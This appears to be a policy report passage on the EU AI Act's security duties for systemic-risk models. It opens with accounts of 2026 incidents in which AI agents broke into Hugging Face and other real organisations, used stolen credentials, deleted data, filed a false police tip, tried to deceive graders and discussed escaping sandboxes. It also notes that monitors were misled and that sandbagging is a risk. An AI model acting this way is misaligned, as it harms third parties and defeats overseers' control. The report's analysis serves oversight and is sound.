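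Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents quickly found a shortcut to the flags, but they had read the published description of the test and reasoned that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained a flag. So they looked for other people's ExploitGym data on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how flags were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

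OpenAI's first statement described the agents as trying to steal test solutions. Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI without payment and read transcripts that the company supplied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that they noted any important removals.

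By one count, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, often after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical or outside their task. In an example from OpenAI, one agent paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part, and some disrupted the transfer of private data.

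The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool the company used to monitor its security. They used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

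Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and by the next day had found that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had built the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open, so none of the models had to break out of the test environment. The two victims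 that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

| Model | What it did | When the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
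| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that had a similar name to its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

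These were pre-release evaluations, so customers could not yet use the versions Anthropic was testing. Anthropic later released Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as products.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. Its reason was that the models had received false information about where they were. Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that explanation because the explanation had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

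Researchers later restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but mostly continued the attack. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs without the run's history were much more likely to identify them as coming from real systems. Anthropic now describes two faults: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and "recklessness", in which it keeps trying to solve a task even when that could cause harm.

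The experiments also weakened July's most encouraging finding, that the newest model had stopped by itself. When researchers restarted that model, it continued the attack in most reruns, so the earlier stop may have been luck.

Mythos 5 was also involved in the incident at AISI, where the internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that the model used fake identities to deceive people and tried to plant malicious code.

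### Agents on public websites

Many of the incidents made public in the autumn were less serious, but they show how widely agents had spread unnoticed. On 4 September Reuters reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had spent weeks that spring using DseWiki, a little-used German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. In *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, Cornelißen (2026) places the wiki in Graz, Austria, though most reports called it a German site, and counts 13,400 posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 posts under 3,700 names. The agents shared test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions.

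Researchers from the non-profit group Nightingale discovered the posts and recognised the agents by their speed and by user names such as "OpenAIResearcher". medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026) reports that when a moderator began deleting entries in June, the agents made backup copies on other sites. It also reports that OpenAI managers had known about the case for weeks without making it public. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and had worked with outsiders in good faith.

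Within days, researchers had found traces of the same activity on more than 20 other sites, including several universities' link shorteners and RubyGems, a directory from which programmers install Ruby software. *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Reuters' judgement that the behaviour was not hacking and was in some respects "closer to spam". That seems right for most of the sites, although one expert regarded the agents' attempts to manipulate DseWiki itself as attempted hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers think different agents attacked Hugging Face, because these ones had permission to use the web.

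On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, points out that no break-in succeeded, but that the Foundation discovered the activity and OpenAI apparently did not.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released four days later, describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a police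 department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

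Submitting the false tip took no hacking skill. An agent that can fill in a form can waste an investigator's time, and a test of cyber capability would not detect that risk.

### Capability, behaviour and security practice

The Hugging Face case is by far the strongest evidence of capability among the model incidents. The agents found unknown flaws in production systems whose owners had no part in the test, and combined those flaws into a working attack. Anthropic's models mostly got in through weak passwords and other basic mistakes, so their incidents reveal little about the limits of their skill. OpenAI's agents also had the advantage of numbers. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents, by dividing up the work, reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. An evaluation that tests one agent at a time could therefore underestimate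 what a few hundred can do together.

The models' behaviour is harder to assess, because it depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and found that the model took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true, so the real rate could be lower. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and supporting software of the ChatGPT product. Customers thus get a much safer version than the one in the laboratory. (Whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing is a separate question.)

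Anthropic's models worked alone and kept to the exercise they had been given, however recklessly. But in the OpenAI incident, which the company called a "warning shot", some agents abandoned their own tasks to gather credentials and access for the group. Nobody had given them that goal, and their conduct is closer to what the Code means by loss of control.

Better security practice could have prevented most of the harm, whatever the models' faults. OpenAI had a system that monitors its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these evaluations. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic and Irregular had failed to check whether their test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic has since added a program that blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment before the action runs (Anthropic,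 *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can repeat its mistakes. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on old records, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour.

There have probably been more incidents than are on record. Anthropic found its break-ins only because it searched for them after OpenAI's announcement, and its first search missed one. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Meta has also reported that one of its models hacked real systems during testing. Other developers may have had similar incidents without knowing it, especially if they have not searched their records.

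## Which models carry the security duties

The duties in Article 55 bind a company only if it provides a systemic-risk model, so whether they apply depends on how its model is classified. The main guide to classification is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

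### General-purpose models

A model has to be general-purpose before the question of systemic risk arises. Under Article 3(63), such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many products. (The definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research or testing before release.)

This definition contains no numbers, so the Commission added a rule of thumb. It expects a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. (Parameters are another name for the weights.)

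The rule has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, but a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can do many different things well.

### High-impact capabilities

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission confirms that this threshold is not fixed, so it rises as models improve.

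A relative standard works poorly for security, because a model that can break into a hospital's network can still do so after a better model comes out. The provider of an open-weight model months behind the leaders could argue that the model is not among the most advanced, even if it can do everything that worried testers half a year earlier.

In practice, most models that carry the security duties do so because of the presumption in Article 51(2), which applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers chose this threshold to single out the most advanced models. Training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold, as shown in the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

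### Calculating training compute

For many language models, a provider can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameter.

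| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 70 billion | 36 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1 trillion, with 40 billion active for each token | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

The 70-billion-parameter model reaches the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. That is a realistic amount, since the Commission's examples include two much smaller models trained on 36 trillion. The model in the last row is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the parameters process each token. The formula applies to this design only if the provider counts just the active parameters, so a very large model can fall well below the threshold.

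A provider can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, the chips have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieve half of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

The cumulative total includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and the computation used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The total excludes safety tests and failed experiments. The Commission treats a provider's later updates as part of the same model, so a model can also cross the threshold after its release.

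Estimates may be wrong by up to 30 per cent. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25.

### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Providers reserve computing capacity long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission then.

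*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that developers usually know a few weeks before a training run that it will cross the compute threshold. It adds that notice given this early is of little use for assessing risk, because there is no trained model to test. It proposes that providers report again when training ends and once more when the model is final.

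When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can try to show that the model is not among the most advanced, for instance with benchmark scores or, before training, forecast scores. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk and that the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties. This is the right approach for security, because attackers have repeatedly used prompts to get past models' refusals.

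*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class only if it has high-impact capabilities and also exhibits "systemic risk" as Article 3(65) defines it. The Commission instead places a model in the class as soon as it has the capabilities and leaves it to the provider to argue for removal. The Commission's reading fits the text better, since Article 52(2) would have little purpose if the absence of risk already kept a model out of the class.

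### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII sets out the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
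- its reach in the EU market, which is presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end users.

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The provider must wait six months before asking it to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this route to ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP. It argues that the Commission could designate ESM3 because of its specific type of input and output. But ESM3 must first count as general-purpose, which is harder to show because it generates proteins rather than language and so does not meet the Commission's rule of thumb. A specialised model could therefore be useful for making a biological weapon and still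 fall outside Article 55 because it is too narrow.

Designation also requires the Commission to find the model and build a case, which does not seem to have been a priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that listed further work on the systemic-risk criteria as "de-prioritised" for the year.

### Companies that modify a model

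A company that builds a product on someone else's model does not normally become the model's provider. But if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that brings the model into the EU inside its own product counts as the provider, and may have to evaluate a model it did not train.

A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification is large enough. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another five trillion tokens. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

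A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model meets this test must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55 itself. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large.

The test is a poor guide to security because a small change can make a model much more dangerous. Fine-tuning the same model on ten million tokens so that it stops refusing harmful requests would take 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 500,000 times below the one-third mark. The Commission could still treat the company that did this as a provider, because the compute figure is only a proxy for a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". But a company that relied on the figure would conclude that it had no duties. Another study in the same series as that of Erben and colleagues proposes classifying modified models by how their behaviour has changed, which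 is closer to what matters for security.

### What the open-source exemption removes

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out which duties remain:

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Documentation for downstream developers | Exempt | Applies |
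| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
| Article 55 | Does not apply | Applies |

An open-weight model qualifies only if the provider also publishes information on the model's architecture and use, and the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence that allows only research or requires large companies to obtain separate permission does not qualify. The licence may forbid uses that seriously endanger public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate.

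Publishing the weights therefore never exempts a provider from Article 55. This is sensible because nobody can recall published weights. The threshold is again the weak point. If a company published the trillion-parameter model in the table above under a qualifying licence, it would need only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the model turned out to have high-impact capabilities or the Commission designated it.

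### How well compute predicts danger

Compute is a useful measure because a provider can estimate it before training the model. A benchmark can measure a model only after training, and the score depends on the instructions, tools and time testers give the model. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check a compute figure against hardware records without seeing the model's details. Training cost also rises with compute, so the rule mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

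The compute figure is harder to dispute than a test score, but there is no standard way to measure compute across different designs. The AI Office might need data from cloud companies to detect an undeclared training run, and it is unclear whether the Act lets it demand that data.

Compute also predicts general ability better than it predicts particular skills. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs produced models better at predicting text. The link with average performance across many tasks is weaker, and compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Article 55 largely concerns particular skills, such as finding software flaws. This is less of a problem for cyber offence than it may be for biology, because AISI found that cyber skill tends to come with general progress in programming.

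Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent", weakens the link further. The student acquires some of the parent's abilities for much less compute, and the Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. A company could therefore train a very capable model and sell only a student that stays below 10^25 FLOP.

Many current models also reason by writing out long intermediate steps before they answer. This can greatly improve the result, as it did in AISI's cyber tests, but the computation does not count towards the threshold because it happens when the model is used. The training that teaches a model to reason does count, but it can be a modest part of the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that training after the initial run used about 20 per cent of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model.

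The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling about 13-fold a year, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). The paper's example is the price of answering a question, not of training a model, so the estimate does not show how far the threshold should move. It does mean that an attacker can buy far more run-time reasoning for the same money. Developers also need less training compute over time to reach a given level of ability, so a model just below 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one just above it could when negotiators agreed on that figure in 2023.

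The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so more and more models exceed a fixed compute threshold. The threshold can cover ageing models that pose little risk while missing newer, more efficient models that pose more. Raising it would exempt more of the low-risk models but also miss more of the riskier, efficient ones.

### Proposals for a different trigger

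Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because they think 10^25 covers too many older models for regulators to examine properly. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the threshold twice a year. One option is to keep it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If training runs kept growing at the 2018–2024 rate, that threshold would rise tenfold about every 18 months.

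This would make the AI Office's workload manageable, but the presumption would no longer cover the 400-billion-parameter model in the example or many open-weight models that follow some months behind the leaders. A higher threshold is safe only if the Commission is willing to designate dangerous models below it, and the Commission has set aside work on the criteria for doing so.

Other proposals would measure capability directly. Recital 111, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, already calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes statistically reducing a model's results on a varied set of benchmarks to a few numbers that represent general capability, then using those numbers to identify the most advanced models. This would catch a distilled model that the compute threshold misses. But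 the results are available only after training, and a model such as GPT-6 Astra might deliberately underperform. A measure of general capability could also miss a model that is exceptional in only one field, such as virology.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. This measure makes sense for harms such as bias, which grow with the number of users, but it is much less useful for security, because one criminal group with a capable model can do a lot of damage.

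The think tank CERRE (2025) objects more broadly that "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" depart significantly from the technological neutrality of the original Act, which regulated systems according to their context.

Lawmakers could instead place the duties on companies, such as any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research. Such a developer would be responsible for all its models, including distilled ones, and nobody would have to recount FLOP after each update. But a spending test would miss a small firm that modifies a powerful open-weight model. It would also need new legislation, because Article 51(3) only lets the Commission amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators.

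The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold itself through a delegated act, and governments have been asking it to do so for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The European Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

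## Assessing the risk before release

Article 55(1)(a) and (b) require providers to evaluate a systemic-risk model and to assess and mitigate its risks. Neither these provisions nor the Code sets a limit on acceptable risk, but the Code gives providers a procedure for choosing a limit and checking a model against it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text.

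A provider that has signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) writes down its rules, identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the provider adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

### Written rules and named people

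The Code calls the written rules a Safety and Security Framework. In it, the provider explains how it will test its models, how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it will add as models become more dangerous. The provider must also forecast when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level reached so far, and state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed.

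The provider has to write the framework before it knows the final test results. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this critical because it stops a provider from changing its risk tolerance just before a release. A provider can still update its framework later, but it must log what changed and why, and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

| Step | Deadline |
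|---|---|
| Complete the framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after completing it |
| Send the AI Office a report on the model | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the provider is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Update that report | At least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions |
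| Review the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it |

Commitment 8 requires the provider to assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, managing them, monitoring how the company manages them, and checking that the arrangement works. In the example arrangement, a board committee oversees the risks, and the heads of research or product manage them. An executive who runs neither research nor product does the monitoring, so the person responsible for releasing the model is not the only one judging whether it is safe. The European Commission's legal analysis of this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, includes a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities.

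### From a list of risks to an estimate

The provider starts with five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Under each type, it lists the risks its model might pose and keeps those that are systemic as the Act defines the term. It always keeps the four risks that the Code makes compulsory, which include cyber offence and loss of control. The provider also considers where a risk could come from, including the model's tendencies, its abilities and the tools it can use. The Code's examples include a tendency to collude with other AI models and an ability to recognise evaluations.

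For each risk, the provider then writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen. Under the Code, the provider decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. These choices matter a lot because the tests have to match the attackers in the scenarios. A provider that considers only a lone amateur will run easier tests than one that considers an organised criminal group.

The analysis combines tests of the model with information from other sources, such as incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. The provider uses these to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a percentage range paired with an amount of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". Two providers could therefore assess equally dangerous models and produce estimates that can't be compared.

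### Standards for the tests

Appendix 3 of the Code sets the standards for evaluations in a full assessment. A result has to be accurate under the test conditions, fairly reflect how the model behaves outside the test, and be reproducible by others.

Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which the Code calls elicitation. They must be at least as good at this as the attackers in the scenario, and must give the model the tools that customers' versions will have. They may need to write better instructions, allow the model more computing time or fine-tune it. They must minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. Testers therefore need adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and internal calculations.

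The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and test methods, so a provider that allows less does not automatically break the Code.

Outside evaluators also have to test the model. They must not depend on the provider for money, operations or management. A provider can go without them if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

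The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators' qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and says its views may change, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Independence will be difficult to score because even an evaluator who takes no money from a provider needs the provider's permission to test its next model before release, and so may hesitate to publish a damaging report.

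### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider divides it into tiers defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For risks other than the four on the Code's compulsory list, the provider may use different criteria if tiers do not suit those risks.

The provider must then apply a safety margin, which means acting before a measured result reaches the limit. The margin has to allow for testers failing to draw out the model's full ability, improvements after the test, and attackers defeating the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be.

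Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue to develop a model, make it available or use it only if the provider finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider must act before going further. It can hold the model back, restrict access to it or add safeguards, and must then repeat the assessment.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a provider is preparing to release a model that writes and runs software. The provider's staff describe a scenario in which three criminals use the model to lock a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. The criminals can use ready-made attack tools but cannot find their way through a large network.

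The provider takes its tier from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for developers to adapt. A model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at offensive tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer has to verify the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber abilities, monitor accounts for criminal use, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and filter its inputs and outputs. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough.

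The provider's testers turn off the model's refusals and give it tools that the criminals could get. The model succeeds half the time at tasks of about six hours. An outside evaluator with better supporting software measures seven hours, and the provider uses this higher figure.

The decision now depends on the safety margin. With a margin of 10 per cent, the provider treats the eight-hour tier as reached at 7.2 hours, so the model, at seven hours, is still below it. With a margin of 25 per cent, the provider treats the tier as reached at six hours, and the model is above it. The smaller margin would be hard to defend. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it rises from seven hours to eight in less than a month. That estimate describes successive models, but updates and better tools can also improve a model after release.

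The provider chooses the larger margin and estimates the risk. It puts the chance of such an attack within a year, without the extra safeguards, at 20 to 40 per cent, with damage of €50 million to €100 million. Its framework permits a chance of at most 5 per cent, so it cannot release the model yet. It adds METR's safeguards, hires people to try to defeat them and assesses the risk again. The new estimate is 2 to 5 per cent, so the provider releases the model. If the hired attackers had found a reliable way past the safeguards, the provider would have had to withhold the cyber abilities or the whole model.

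The weakest step is the one from seven hours to 20 to 40 per cent, because the decision to sell the model depends on that percentage and the test did not measure what determines it. Other testers could check the seven hours, which came from the test. The percentage depends on how many such criminals there are, whether they would choose this model and how well hospitals defend themselves.

### What the AI Office receives

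The provider explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must include the reasons for finding the risks acceptable, the safety margin, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The provider also supplies the test results, at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. The random examples let officials see more than the runs the provider would have picked.

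The Code does not require the provider to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model. If the provider uses the 15-day extension, officials may receive the full report three weeks after the public starts using the model.

The public learns less, because a provider has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises the Code for this because outsiders need to see a company's reasoning to examine it.

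### The lighter route for similar models

A full assessment of every minor model would waste testers' time. The Code therefore reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model. Suppose a provider has fully assessed a large model and now wants to sell a smaller, cheaper version. For each risk, it has to show three things:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the smaller model could cause the harm.
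- The smaller model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from negligible differences.
- It knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The provider then does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates and the published summary. A model may qualify for biological risk and still need full testing for cyber offence.

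A reference model must normally have passed the full assessment itself. But the Code also accepts any model released before July 2025, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Few new frontier models would score as low as one from early 2025, so this exception has limited effect. The reliance on light benchmarks is a bigger problem, because a model that deliberately underperforms on them could avoid the outside tests most likely to reveal the underperformance.

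If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

### How OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra

InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its written rules, the Preparedness Framework. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused the model about a month before its September release because it triggered safety protocols. This order of events resembles Measure 4.2, under which a provider stops after a worrying result until it finds the risk acceptable.

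OpenAI's tier is much harder to measure than METR's. Its definition refers to attacks on "many" hardened systems but gives no number, and OpenAI and its outside tester Irregular may not have meant the same thing by "hardened". Such a tier is probably not "measurable" in the Code's sense. OpenAI chose the Critical rating despite Irregular's more cautious conclusion, so the vague wording did not lead to leniency in this case, but a company under more commercial pressure could use it to justify a lower rating.

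If Critical is still OpenAI's top level for cybersecurity, the rating also means that the company needs to add a level above it, because the Code requires a tier that the model has not reached.

The system card also reports that the model is substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning, according to InfoQ. Under the Code, providers should explain changes such as less legible reasoning to the AI Office. According to Uuk, the Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

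### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In the invented case, the provider chose the tier, the margin and the 5 per cent limit. A competitor could choose a 20 per cent limit and still follow the procedure, as long as it justified that choice to the AI Office. Each company gains from releasing its model early, while most of the people who would suffer from an attack have no say in the limit.

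*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major regulatory framework, in Europe or elsewhere, has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or specified how to verify that a company stays within it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and their supporters point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check evaluation results itself.

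Defenders of self-set limits usually argue that a fixed limit would soon be obsolete, and recent history supports them. METR last revised its eight-hour tier in August 2025, and within a year Claude Mythos Preview was well past that level in AISI's tests. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The Code's chairs, who had seen the Act's compute threshold start to become outdated, recommended reviewing the Code about every two years.

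This defence works for tests but less well for the amount of harm that a society will tolerate. A model that can carry out an eight-hour attack on a hospital is no safer because every competitor's model can do the same. The Commission could set a maximum probability for a given level of damage, which would stay meaningful as models improve, and leave providers to choose the tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that other critical industries, such as aviation, normally apply risk thresholds consistently, and suggests that doing so could help with AI.

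AI developers have no data on large-scale cyber attacks comparable to aviation's decades of accident records. A legal maximum of 5 per cent would mean little if one honest team could estimate the risk at 2 per cent and another at 30. For now, the Commission could more usefully set minimum capability tiers for the four compulsory risks and revise them every few months. Providers would still judge the final risk, but they could no longer avoid extra safeguards by choosing a convenient tier.

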